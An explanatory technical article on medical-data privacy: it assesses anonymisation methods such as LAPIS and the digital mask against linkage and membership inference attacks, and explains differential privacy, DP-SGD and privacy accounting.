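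Most of these methods return an image, but a hospital that publishes embeddings can edit them directly, as in the concept erasure that He and colleagues study. To hide whether a patient has a chest tube, the standard method shifts the embeddings so that patients with and without tubes have the same average. A linear classifier fitted to those embeddings is then guaranteed to learn nothing about tubes. The guarantee covers only linear attackers and only the data used to compute the shift. The method also hides only one yes-or-no fact, so the patient may still be recognisable.

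### LAPIS, from radiograph to release

*LAPIS* combines disentanglement with adversarial training and tests the result against attackers trained on altered images. Its encoder turns a 256 by 256 pixel radiograph into a 32 by 32 grid, with 128 numbers at each position. It then splits the numbers at every position into an identity part, called the residual, and a clinical part.

Training chooses eight directions, all at right angles to one another, and the split uses the same eight at every position. The residual records how far the 128 numbers extend along each direction. The clinical part is what remains of the 128 numbers after subtracting their components along these directions.

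For example, if a patient's code is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the residual is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the code leaves a clinical part of (0.8, −0.6). If another patient's residual is 3, the swapped code is (0.8, −0.6) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8).

The two parts always add up to the original, whatever the directions. Geometry alone does not put identity in one part and disease in the other, so training has to do that with three losses:

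- The identity loss makes the residuals of one patient's separate examinations similar and those of different patients dissimilar. Where possible, it compares patients with the same findings, view and image dimensions, so that the network can't succeed by recognising a chronic disease or a scanner setting.
- The adversary loss works through gradient reversal. A small network examines the clinical parts of two examinations and guesses whether they come from one patient, and the encoder learns to defeat it.
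- The clinical loss keeps fourteen findings predictable from the clinical part.

A decoder trained only on matching parts may produce nonsense when it receives one patient's clinical part and another's residual. *LAPIS* therefore trains on such swaps. It penalises a swapped image if a recognition network can still match it to the source patient, if the predicted findings change, if it doesn't look like a real radiograph, or if encoding it again gives different parts. This step mattered most. Without it, the linkage AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.884, and the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.742.

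At release, *LAPIS* replaces the patient's residual with a blend of two donors' residuals. This hid patients better than using a single donor's residual, which left linkage at 0.848 and would also substitute one real identity for another. But a blend may still expose the donors. Montenegro and Cardoso averaged real identities in iris images and measured how confidently a recogniser matched the result to a patient in the training data. Its confidence was 36% when they averaged six identities and 7% when they averaged all of them. *LAPIS* reports no attacks that target the donors, so how well its donor filter works is unknown.

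### What the trained attackers could still do

*LAPIS* divided the patients in ChestX-ray14 into three separate groups. It trained the anonymiser on 18,510 patients, then trained three attacking networks on original and altered images of those patients and tested them on linking the altered images of 7,588 others. To measure usefulness, it trained a diagnostic network on the altered images and tested it on real radiographs from the remaining 4,707 patients.

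The first two columns of scores below show the most successful attacker's AUC, first for linking an image to a different examination of the same patient, then for linking it to its own original. The third shows the share of images whose original ranked first in a search that compares image structure without any training.

| Images released | Other examination (AUC) | Own original (AUC) | Original ranked first | Diagnosis (AUC) |
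|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.974 | 0.999 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Encoded and redrawn only | 0.961 | 0.983 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
| Noise added to the whole code | 0.897 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 0.741 |
| Eight random directions replaced | 0.912 | 0.936 | 78.6% | 0.771 |
| Residual from one donor | 0.848 | 0.881 | 47.2% | 0.773 |
| Li and colleagues' method, adapted | 0.869 | 0.904 | 58.1% | 0.779 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 0.784 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
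| *LAPIS* | 0.791 | 0.868 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

The second row is the reconstruction control, in which the radiograph passes through the encoder and decoder with nothing replaced. Attackers still scored 0.961 on these images, so nearly all of the fall to 0.791 comes from replacing the residual. If they had failed here, the reason would have been that they were unfamiliar with redrawn radiographs, as seems to have happened in the work of Li and colleagues.

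*LAPIS* reports a diagnostic loss of 0.012 relative to the control, which is within the limit of 0.02 that it set in advance. But redrawing accounts for another 0.014, so the images a hospital would release have a total loss of 0.026 compared with unaltered radiographs.

An average over fourteen findings can also hide a large loss in one of them. The AUC for emphysema, a lung disease that appears as faint, diffuse changes in texture, fell by 0.034 relative to the control. *LAPIS* suggests that replacing the residual disturbs this kind of texture because it changes the image smoothly over wide areas. The AUC for hernia fell by 0.043, but only 28 test patients had one, so this drop could be due to chance.

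PriCheXy-Net was better than *LAPIS* at hiding which original an image came from. It bends the ribs and the outline of the lungs, whereas *LAPIS* mostly preserves their shape for clinical reasons. The better method for protecting patients therefore depends on whether the attacker has the original radiograph or a different one.

The clinical part also contains identity information. A classifier trained to link patients from it had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.943 from the residual. The true leakage is probably higher, because attackers linked released images with an AUC of 0.791, and the clinical part is the only thing in those images that comes from the patient, apart from some coarse matching in the choice of donors. The separation also fails in the other direction, since the discarded residual predicts disease with an AUC of 0.661.

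### Why PriCheXy-Net scored 0.577 and then 0.826

PriCheXy-Net reduced diagnostic performance by 0.043 in its own study and 0.044 in *LAPIS*, but its linkage score rose from 0.577 in the first to 0.826 in the second.

*LAPIS* attributes the rise to a change of task, saying that the original study matched images to their own sources while the new one matches different examinations. This explanation does not fit well, because Packhäuser and colleagues describe their same-patient pairs as two different radiographs. Even when *LAPIS* matched PriCheXy-Net's images to their own sources, the score was 0.784, still far above 0.577. Differences in the two tests' patients and rules for choosing pairs may account for some of the gap.

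The attackers differ much more clearly. On unaltered radiographs, the attacker in the original PriCheXy-Net study scored 0.818 and the best one in *LAPIS* scored 0.974. An earlier recogniser from the PriCheXy-Net group scored 0.994, but it was trained on 800,000 pairs of images, while the PriCheXy-Net study had 10,000 training pairs. That study also retrained its attacker on bent images only, although the test compared bent images with real ones. The attackers in *LAPIS* were trained on mixed pairs.

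The 0.791 for *LAPIS* is likewise the score of the best of three attacking networks on 7,588 patients from one public dataset. It also depends on how the test pairs were chosen. The score fell to 0.742 when the different-patient pairs had matching image settings, so the networks had been relying partly on the equipment. The published confidence interval, 0.778 to 0.804, accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for a stronger attacker.

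## Why do good accuracy and failed attacks not show that data are anonymous?

Studies of feature-space anonymisation usually report that a diagnostic network still works on the altered data and that an attacker can no longer recognise most of the patients. Neither result shows that the data are anonymous, because the first concerns only the information that the hospital wanted to keep, and the second depends on who attacked and what they knew.

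### What a diagnostic score leaves out

Diagnostic accuracy measures how much information about disease remains in the data after anonymisation. It does not measure how much identifying information remains. An unaltered radiograph, for example, allows the best diagnosis but also identifies the patient almost perfectly.

An embedding has plenty of room for both a patient's findings and their identity. Fourteen yes-or-no findings contain at most 14 bits of information, and 24 bits are enough to single out one person among ten million. An embedding of 512 numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, can hold 16,384 bits.

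Classifiers with nearly the same diagnostic accuracy can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to privacy attacks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained two kinds of small diagnostic classifier on embeddings of chest radiographs from an encoder called RAD-DINO. The linear classifier had a diagnostic AUC of 0.772, and a small neural network had 0.766. But membership inference had an AUC of 0.694 against the linear classifier and 0.907 against the network.

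The same study shows how a failed attack can mislead. Askari and Golnari used a linear erasure method to hide each patient's sex, race and age in the embeddings. A linear attacker's AUC for sex then fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small nonlinear network still reached 0.994.

### The digital mask

The best-documented medical example involves faces. Eye doctors often need to see a patient's face move, but a video of the face identifies the patient. *A digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the video with a computer-drawn one. The software finds landmarks on the face, eyelids and irises in each frame, adjusts a three-dimensional model until its landmarks match, and draws the model instead of the patient. The result looks rather like a plaster cast with moving eyes.

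Doctors examined original and masked videos of 405 people for four eye conditions, including squint and drooping eyelids. Their diagnoses from the two versions agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Yang and colleagues also tested privacy with human viewers and face-recognition programs. The viewers had to pick the right face from five photographs or answer "other". They succeeded 27.3% of the time when shown a mask and 91.3% when shown a cropped photograph. Three face-recognition programs then compared each mask with ordinary images of all 405 patients, and each ranked the right person first less than 2% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe the mask as a way to "irreversibly erase identifiable features" and argue that nobody can turn a mask back into the original video because most of the necessary information is gone.

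But an attacker can identify someone without turning the mask back into a face, by turning other photographs into masks and comparing masks with masks. Meeus, Jain and de Montjoye tested this in *Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (2023). The published code was not sufficient to produce the original masks, so they used a similar public face model, along with YouTube videos of 555 people. When they repeated the original test, comparing masks with ordinary images, the program ranked the right person first 0.7% of the time, compared with the 0.5% Yang and colleagues had reported for the same program. When they masked the reference images as well, the figure rose to 52%.

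In *Reply to: Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) objected that YouTube videos are not clinical recordings, and that a hospital could keep its own face model secret, so that an attacker's masks would not match the hospital's. They also pointed out that both masks of each person came from the same video, whereas a real attacker would not have the clinical video and would need to use another. They said they had aimed to reduce the risk of identification, not to remove it completely.

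The 52% figure may well overstate what an attacker could do with an unrelated photograph, because two frames from one video share a camera and often an expression. But the original test and the repeat that gave 0.7% also took both frames from one video. The only change between 0.7% and 52% was that the reference images were masks too. The low original figure therefore came mostly from comparing two different kinds of picture, not from the loss of identity.

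Keeping the face model secret might help, but neither side measured how much. Meeus and colleagues argue more generally that privacy should not depend on keeping an algorithm secret forever.

A later replacement for the mask has a similar gap in its testing. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Facial Privacy Protection for Ocular Diagnosis*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) blend the patient's eye region into a computer-generated face. A recognition program ranked the right person first for 0% to 4% of images, depending on the pose. The reference images were again ordinary photographs. An attacker could blend those photographs into the same computer-generated face before comparing, and Tan and colleagues report no test of this.

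### Why a failed attack gives only a lower bound

A study can try only some of the possible attackers. Apart from sampling error, the leakage it measures therefore can't exceed what the best possible attacker could achieve, and it may be much lower. The 0.7% and the 52% were both correct measurements of an attack on a mask, but only the 52% is very informative about the risk.

Meeus and colleagues point out that even the 52% is a lower bound for the conditions tested. They ignored the reconstructed eyelids and eyeballs, which a real release would include, and used a recognition program trained on ordinary photographs. A program trained on masks would probably do better.

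The result of an attack also depends on the information the attacker already has. For example, knowing the year of an examination made it much easier to match radiographs to reports.

Attacks also improve. A leading membership inference method from 2022 requires an attacker to train more than 100 reference models to compare with the target model, while a 2024 method needs only one or two. Knolle and colleagues used the newer method against two public chest X-ray models, with one downloaded reference model and no training, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Those scores are hard to compare with others because the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have told the hospitals apart. Still, the attack took very little effort. A hospital can't recall data that others have downloaded, so a release also has to withstand future attacks.

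### Three mistakes in testing privacy defences

By 2024, many published defences against membership inference had no formal proof of privacy but seemed to resist attacks while keeping models accurate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five such defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

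One mistake was to use attacks that ignored how the defence worked. A defence called HAMP hides a model's confidence by replacing its scores with random ones in the same order. The usual attack relies on those scores, and it identified only 2.1% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues identified almost three times as many by checking whether the model still gave the right label to 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image.

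Another mistake was to average attack success over everyone in the dataset. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "name and shame" program that outputs whether one person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, yet the program passes a standard evaluation, and it passes more easily as the dataset grows. Real networks have a milder form of this problem. With the false positive rate again limited to 0.1%, an attack identified 4% of training images overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

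Measuring that last figure took 20,000 trained networks, so Aerni and colleagues suggest a test that needs far fewer. The tester adds a few hundred "canaries" to the training data. These are artificial records, such as photographs with the wrong label, designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones. With 500 canaries and 64 networks, the measured leakage of the five defences rose by a factor of between 2 and more than 50.

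The ranking of the defences also changed. One that trains its final model only on synthetic images had looked like one of the most private, but the attack detected 72.2% of its canaries, which made it the second worst. Another defence, SELENA, came with a proof that querying the model on an image reveals nothing about whether that image was in the training data. The proof did not cover similar images, and the attack detected 52.7% of mislabelled photographs that had a duplicate in the data. This matters for hospitals because patients come back for repeat scans, which often look very alike.

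The last mistake was to compare new defences with poorly tuned versions of DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits each example's influence on every training step and adds noise. Researchers often claimed from these comparisons that their own defence was more accurate. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, with so little noise that its formal guarantee became meaningless. Even so, the other defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD did.

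That comparison also relies on attacks, and on one collection of photographs, so DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee could be weaker than it looks. The experiments tested membership in a training set, not altered scans, but weak attacks can make altered scans look safer than they are too. For example, PriCheXy-Net's images were much easier to link in the *LAPIS* study than in the original PriCheXy-Net study.

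### The patients behind the average

A small calculation shows how much an average can hide. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.99 for 1% of patients and 0.50 for everyone else. The mean is

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.505

which looks like guessing. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, 100 of them would be almost completely exposed.

Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in real medical data. They used seven datasets, two of chest radiographs and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 networks, each on a random half of the patients. Each patient's data were therefore in the training set of about 100 networks and missing from the rest.

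For each record, they compared how confident the two groups of networks were in the correct answer. If the confidence scores in each group follow a bell curve, the attack's AUC for that record is

AUC = Φ( (mean with the record − mean without it) / √(variance with + variance without) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. For example, if the mean confidence is 3 with the record and 1 without it, on a log-odds scale, and both variances are 1, the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92. A patient with several records gets the highest of their AUCs, because an attacker who recognises one record knows that the patient was in the training set.

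In every dataset, the attack was highly effective against a small group of patients, although its overall AUC stayed close to 0.5. Overfitting makes these attacks easier, but Knolle and colleagues took steps to prevent it and used networks that were small by current standards, with about 1.5 million parameters. Careless training alone therefore does not explain the result. Some emergency patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only their age, sex, vital signs and main complaints.

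Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the share of records with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest network to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and finally 1 in 10 as the models grew and became better at diagnosis. The last two models had the same architecture but different image resolutions, so the final increase does not isolate the effect of size. The trend was similar on one of the chest X-ray datasets, but the attacks were generally less successful there.

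Some patient groups were also overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected, and records from Black patients appeared 31% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the networks were trained only to assess breast density. Small groups were generally more exposed than large ones. Knolle and colleagues suggest that group size explains part of these differences, because a network has fewer similar patients to learn from in a small group.

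They then trained networks with differential privacy on the mammograms and the electrocardiograms. The guarantee covered single records, and it is stronger when its parameter, epsilon, is smaller. The attacks became less successful as epsilon fell. In most cases, the attack AUC for every patient stayed within the maximum that the guarantee implied, but at epsilon 1 it exceeded that maximum for some patients.

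This is consistent with the proof, because a guarantee about one record allows more leakage about a patient who contributed several, and the mammogram dataset has about 18 images per patient. Knolle and colleagues expected the excess and recommend a guarantee that covers everything a patient contributed.

Studies still commonly report only averages, even when they test methods with a privacy proof. *DIME* (2026) introduces an attack on image generators and tests it and four other attacks on generators trained with differential privacy. All the AUCs were between 0.481 and 0.529, and the paper calls the training method a "complete defense". The proof limits how much each photograph can leak, but an average AUC near 0.5 can't rule out that some people are exposed.

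### How far to trust the patient-level figures

Two technical problems probably make some patients look more exposed than they are. The first comes from training many networks on overlapping halves of one dataset. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that these networks resemble one another more than they would if each were trained on new patients. This similarity makes the variances in the formula above too small and the AUC too high.

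When each network uses half of the data, the simplest correction doubles both variances. An AUC of 0.92 then becomes 0.84, and 0.99 becomes 0.95. This can overcorrect, because part of the variation between networks doesn't depend on which patients they saw. If the correction applies to the medical audit, fewer patients would exceed the threshold of 0.95, but many would still be badly exposed. Jälkö and colleagues agree that averages can hide the people most at risk.

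Taking each patient's highest score creates the other problem, because the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. In a similar audit with classifiers trained on embeddings, Askari and Golnari shuffled the membership labels so that no real leakage remained, and 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61. Noise of this size can't explain AUCs near 1, but it might explain part of the excess at epsilon 1, where the implied limit is much lower.

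How each patient is scored also changes who appears to be at risk. Patients with many images looked much more exposed when Askari and Golnari used the highest score, but this effect mostly disappeared when they used the average or picked one image at random. Unusual patients, such as those with many findings or rare ones, still tended to be more exposed.

A different objection is that membership inference is only a weak threat in practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reach this conclusion in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, after setting out conditions for a realistic threat. They argue that treating attack scores as a measure of privacy leads developers to adopt overly strong defences that make models less useful.

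This warning is reasonable for a model trained on a general population, but less so for one trained only on cancer patients. Either way, the objection is that a successful attack may do little harm, which gives no reason to think that a failed attack proves safety.

### Memorising a patient and knowing medicine

Successful predictions about a patient can also mislead, because they may come from general medical patterns rather than memorised patient data. Comparing networks trained with and without the patient's data separates the two explanations, because both groups learn the same medical patterns and differ only in whether their training data included the patient. But auditors are unlikely to train a large foundation model 200 times to make this comparison.

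Tonekaboni and colleagues developed six tests that can be run on a single trained model. They applied the tests to EHRMamba2, which was trained on hospital records and continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. In one test, they removed every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, gave the model part of the remaining history, and checked whether it produced the diagnosis anyway.

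The model's AUC for infectious diseases was 0.548 when it had only basic facts such as age, and 0.742 with the first 50 codes of the patient's record. The results for substance abuse and mental illness were similar. A competent doctor would also guess better after reading more of the history, so the increase alone isn't evidence of memorisation, even though it looks like leakage that grows with the attacker's knowledge.

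To test whether a model has memorised a patient's record or learned a general medical pattern, Tonekaboni and colleagues change a detail that helps to identify the patient, such as age or a rare diagnosis, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Suppose the model predicts alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a certain history, but not for a 49-year-old with the same history. One year of age is unlikely to explain the difference medically, so the model may have memorised a patient's record. In two cases they examined, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions remained similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. The model predicted alcohol abuse less often at much older ages, as one would expect if it had learned a real medical pattern.

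The test is harder to interpret when the changed detail matters medically, as a rare diagnosis usually does. A similar problem arose when Tonekaboni and colleagues gave the model an age and a diagnosis that appeared only once in the training data. Two of the results looked worrying, but one of the diagnoses was sedative dependence, which itself implies substance abuse, so the model could have predicted substance abuse without having memorised it.

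EHRMamba2 did well on the broader tests. Classifiers trained on its embeddings could not predict the sensitive diagnoses better than chance, and a membership attack on 10,000 samples found no significant difference between patients in the training data and those outside it. But both results are averages, so they could miss a small group of exposed patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend testing membership for individuals.

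### What attacks are good for

A single successful attack can refute a claim that data are anonymous. One well-chosen comparison showed that masks still carried identifying information, and no number of further failures by ordinary face recognition could change that.

Attack tests can also rank methods if each method is tested with an attack adapted to it and the methods have similar diagnostic accuracy. The ranking holds only for the attacks tested, but it can still help developers make better choices without a formal proof. In the audit by Askari and Golnari, the small neural network on RAD-DINO embeddings left 59.6% of patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9, compared with 1.4% for an equally accurate linear classifier. Stopping the network's training after 5 passes through the data instead of 30 also removed most of the excess leakage with no loss of accuracy.

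Attacks are also useful alongside a proof. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) presents a formal guarantee for a model that predicts from tables of data, then uses attacks to measure the exposure of each of 1,014 records about pregnancy risks. It states that such attacks cannot establish differential privacy.

Finally, hospitals can use attacks to find the patients who most need protection. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that records far from the centre of their class are especially vulnerable, even in models that do not overfit. A hospital could look for such records before it releases anything. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) offers a quick way to screen for exposed records without training more models.

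Deleting the most exposed records often exposes others that had been safe, according to the same study. Researchers call this the privacy onion effect. A hospital would have to retrain and retest its diagnostic model after each deletion, and it would keep losing the unusual cases that are most important for training the model.

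## What does differential privacy prove, and what does it leave unprotected?

Differential privacy (DP) gives an upper limit on leakage, which a failed attack does not. Its definition compares what a procedure might produce with and without one person's data.

### The definition

Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a training program that adds random noise. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which means that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible results,

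Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that M gives a result in S when it runs on D. The randomness comes only from M, so the inequality has to hold for every patient in every dataset, however unusual. It also has to hold with D and D′ swapped, so neither probability can be much larger than the other.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose S contains every model that gives a particular radiograph at least a 90% chance of pneumonia, and that training without this radiograph produces such a model 20% of the time. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, training with the radiograph can produce such a model at most 22.1% of the time, because the ratio cannot exceed e^0.1, which is about 1.105.

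Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, and a guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure DP. When δ is above zero, a procedure that publishes each patient's record with probability δ satisfies the definition. With 10,000 patients and a δ of 1/10,000, it would publish one record on average. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) therefore insists on a δ far below one divided by the number of records.

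Medical studies often choose a δ close to that fraction. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 0.001 for a model trained on 975 CT scans. They argue that this is safe because the kind of noise used to train networks does not fail by exposing whole records. That is a good defence of their method, but it depends on the kind of noise and cannot be inferred from δ alone. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ.

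Definitions also differ on what makes two datasets neighbours. In some, one dataset can be turned into the other by adding or removing a record, and in others by replacing one. According to Vadhan, the two conventions give distances that differ by at most a factor of two for datasets of the same size.

### The limit on an attacker

Suppose an attacker sees the released model and has to decide whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. Let S be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "yes". The probability of a "yes" when the record was there is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability of a "yes" when it was not is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes

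TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

A mirror-image inequality limits the attacker's success at recognising people who were not in the data:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a mechanism is differentially private exactly when these two inequalities hold for every attack and every pair of neighbouring datasets.

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Ignoring the tiny δ, an attacker who wrongly identifies 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members. The two inequalities also limit the attack's AUC to 0.73.

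At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. The first inequality then gives an upper bound of 298% on the true-positive rate, which is no constraint, and the second gives 99.97%.

The same ratio limits how much the release can change an attacker's beliefs. Under pure DP, the attacker's odds that a patient is in the dataset can grow by at most a factor of e^ε. An initial probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.27% at ε = 1, but to 75% at ε = 8.

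Auditors can use the inequality to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. If an attack detects 5% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 50, so a pure DP guarantee must have an ε of at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer's claim of ε = 1 would therefore be wrong. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) adds that the measured rates need statistical support, since they could violate the inequality by chance even when the guarantee holds.

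### How much noise is enough

The amount of noise depends on the computation's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖

Here f is the computation before noise is added, the maximum is over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, and the double bars mean the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

For example, suppose a hospital wants to publish the average age of 1,000 patients and treats every age as lying between 0 and 100. Replacing one patient can change the average by at most 100/1,000, so the sensitivity is 0.1 years. Without the limits on age, a single typing error could move the average by any amount, so the sensitivity would have no bound.

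The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the usual formula:

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 years, so the published average remains useful. Gaussian noise always needs a positive δ because some results, far out in the tails of the curve, are much more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour. These results are very rare, and δ allows for them.

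When ε is large, the formula can add too little noise to give the promised guarantee. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) showed that this happens for some values of ε and δ. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 times the sensitivity. The correct value is 0.50, according to exact calculations in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025).

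### Training a network

Each training step updates the network using a gradient computed from a batch of examples. One unusual scan can produce a very large gradient, so the sensitivity of an ordinary training step has no known limit.

DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) developed into its standard form, solves this problem by clipping. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on 153,502 chest radiographs, each image had a 0.08% chance of entering each batch, which made about 128 images per batch.
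2. Compute a separate gradient g for each image.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set C to 1.5. A gradient of (6, 8) has length 10, so it shrinks to (0.9, 1.2), while a gradient shorter than 1.5 stays the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one image now changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C.
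5. Add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to C. Divide by the batch size and update the network.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Clipping the average gradient, as ordinary training often does, would not be enough here because one extreme image could still dominate the average. The network also can't contain batch normalisation, a common type of layer, because it mixes information from all the images in a batch, and the developer could no longer isolate each image's gradient. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues replaced it with a layer that processes each image separately.

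In one study, 150 passes through the data came to about 180,000 steps. Privacy loss adds up over these steps, so the running total matters a great deal, and better mathematics can lower the calculated total without any change to the training. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) reports an ε of 0.52 for a pneumonia classifier with one accounting method and about 0.6 with another. For a network that outlines the liver on CT scans, the figures were 0.12 and 0.35.

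A lower ε is a stronger guarantee only if the calculation is sound. Ziller and colleagues calculated theirs with Gaussian DP, then a new accounting framework. Gomez and colleagues warn that early work with this framework used approximations that could underestimate ε, and they provide a way to compute a true upper bound.

### Later attacks and further releases

Once a hospital has released a differentially private model, no further analysis of the model can weaken the guarantee, a property known as post-processing. Any such analysis is a function F of the released model. F gives a result in a set T exactly when the model belongs to S, the set of models for which F gives a result in T. The definition of differential privacy already covers every set S, so the guarantee holds for any F.

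Outside data doesn't help the attacker get around the limit either. The definition compares results computed with and without the patient's record, and the attacker has the same outside data in both cases. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of anonymised film ratings that Netflix published, which researchers linked to named reviews on a public website. If Netflix had released only differentially private results, the reviews would have helped an attacker no more against people in the data than against people outside it.

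Each further release from the original data adds to the privacy loss, and composition theorems bound the total. In the simplest theorem, the epsilons add up because the probability ratios multiply, and the deltas add up too. If a hospital trains five models on the same patients, each with ε = 1, the total ε is at most 5. The releases can come from different databases, so the sum also covers a patient whose data two hospitals use. But the hospitals may not know about each other's releases, in which case nobody tracks that patient's total.

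When there are many releases, simple addition overstates the loss. Some results make a patient's membership look more likely and others make it look less likely, so they partly cancel out. Kairouz and colleagues quote an earlier theorem for k releases, each with pure DP at the same ε:

total ε = k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

For 1,000 releases with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 10. The theorem gives 1.6 if the hospital accepts an overall δ of 0.00001. Kairouz and colleagues later found the exact limit for such combinations. Better accounting slows the growth of the total, but Dwork and Roth stress that overly accurate answers to too many questions will eventually destroy privacy under any method.

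### Training patients and new patients

DP-SGD is normally a form of central DP, in which patients trust a hospital with their raw data and the hospital adds noise to a result computed from many records. In local DP, each person adds noise to their own data before sharing it.

The classic local method is randomised response, which dates from surveys in the 1960s. Suppose each patient answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one patient as from another, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can still estimate the share of patients whose true answer is "yes". If 35% answer "yes", the true share is about (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 20%.

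Local DP requires much less trust than central DP but loses far more accuracy. In Vadhan's analysis, the error in an estimated proportion is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people under local DP, and to the number of people under central DP. With 10,000 people and the same ε, the local error is roughly 100 times larger.

The word "local" has a looser meaning when several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Mohammadi and colleagues use it to mean that each hospital adds noise to its model updates before sending them to a central server. This protects patients from the server, but each patient still has to trust their own hospital with the raw scan.

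Central DP during training does not protect a new patient whose scan the finished encoder later processes, because the noise was added before that scan arrived. An ordinary encoder always computes the same embedding from the same scan. Let S contain only the new patient's embedding. The encoder produces it with probability 1 from this scan and with probability 0 from a scan that has a different embedding. A DP guarantee for the new scan would therefore require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for any useful δ, however large ε is.

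A patient whose scan was used to train the encoder has the same problem if the hospital publishes that patient's embedding. The guarantee limits the scan's influence on the encoder but does not cover the separate release of the embedding.

A hospital could apply local DP to each embedding, but this conflicts with the purpose of sharing it. Vadhan points out that DP is unsuitable when the aim is to act on a specific individual, such as finding a candidate for a drug trial. Diagnosis also concerns a specific individual, so the result must depend strongly on that patient's scan.

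### One image or one patient

Differential privacy protects whatever counts as one record. If each image is a record, the guarantee applies to each image individually and is weaker for patients who have several images.

To see how much weaker, start with a dataset D₀ that contains five images of one patient and replace them one at a time until none is left in D₅. Under pure DP, each replacement multiplies the limit by e^ε:

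Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(5ε) × Pr[M(D₅) ∈ S]

A record-level ε of 1 therefore becomes a patient-level ε of 5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the largest possible true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to 14.8%. If δ is above zero, it also grows, by a factor of about 86 in this example. The actual leakage may be smaller, but the record-level proof doesn't rule out these values.

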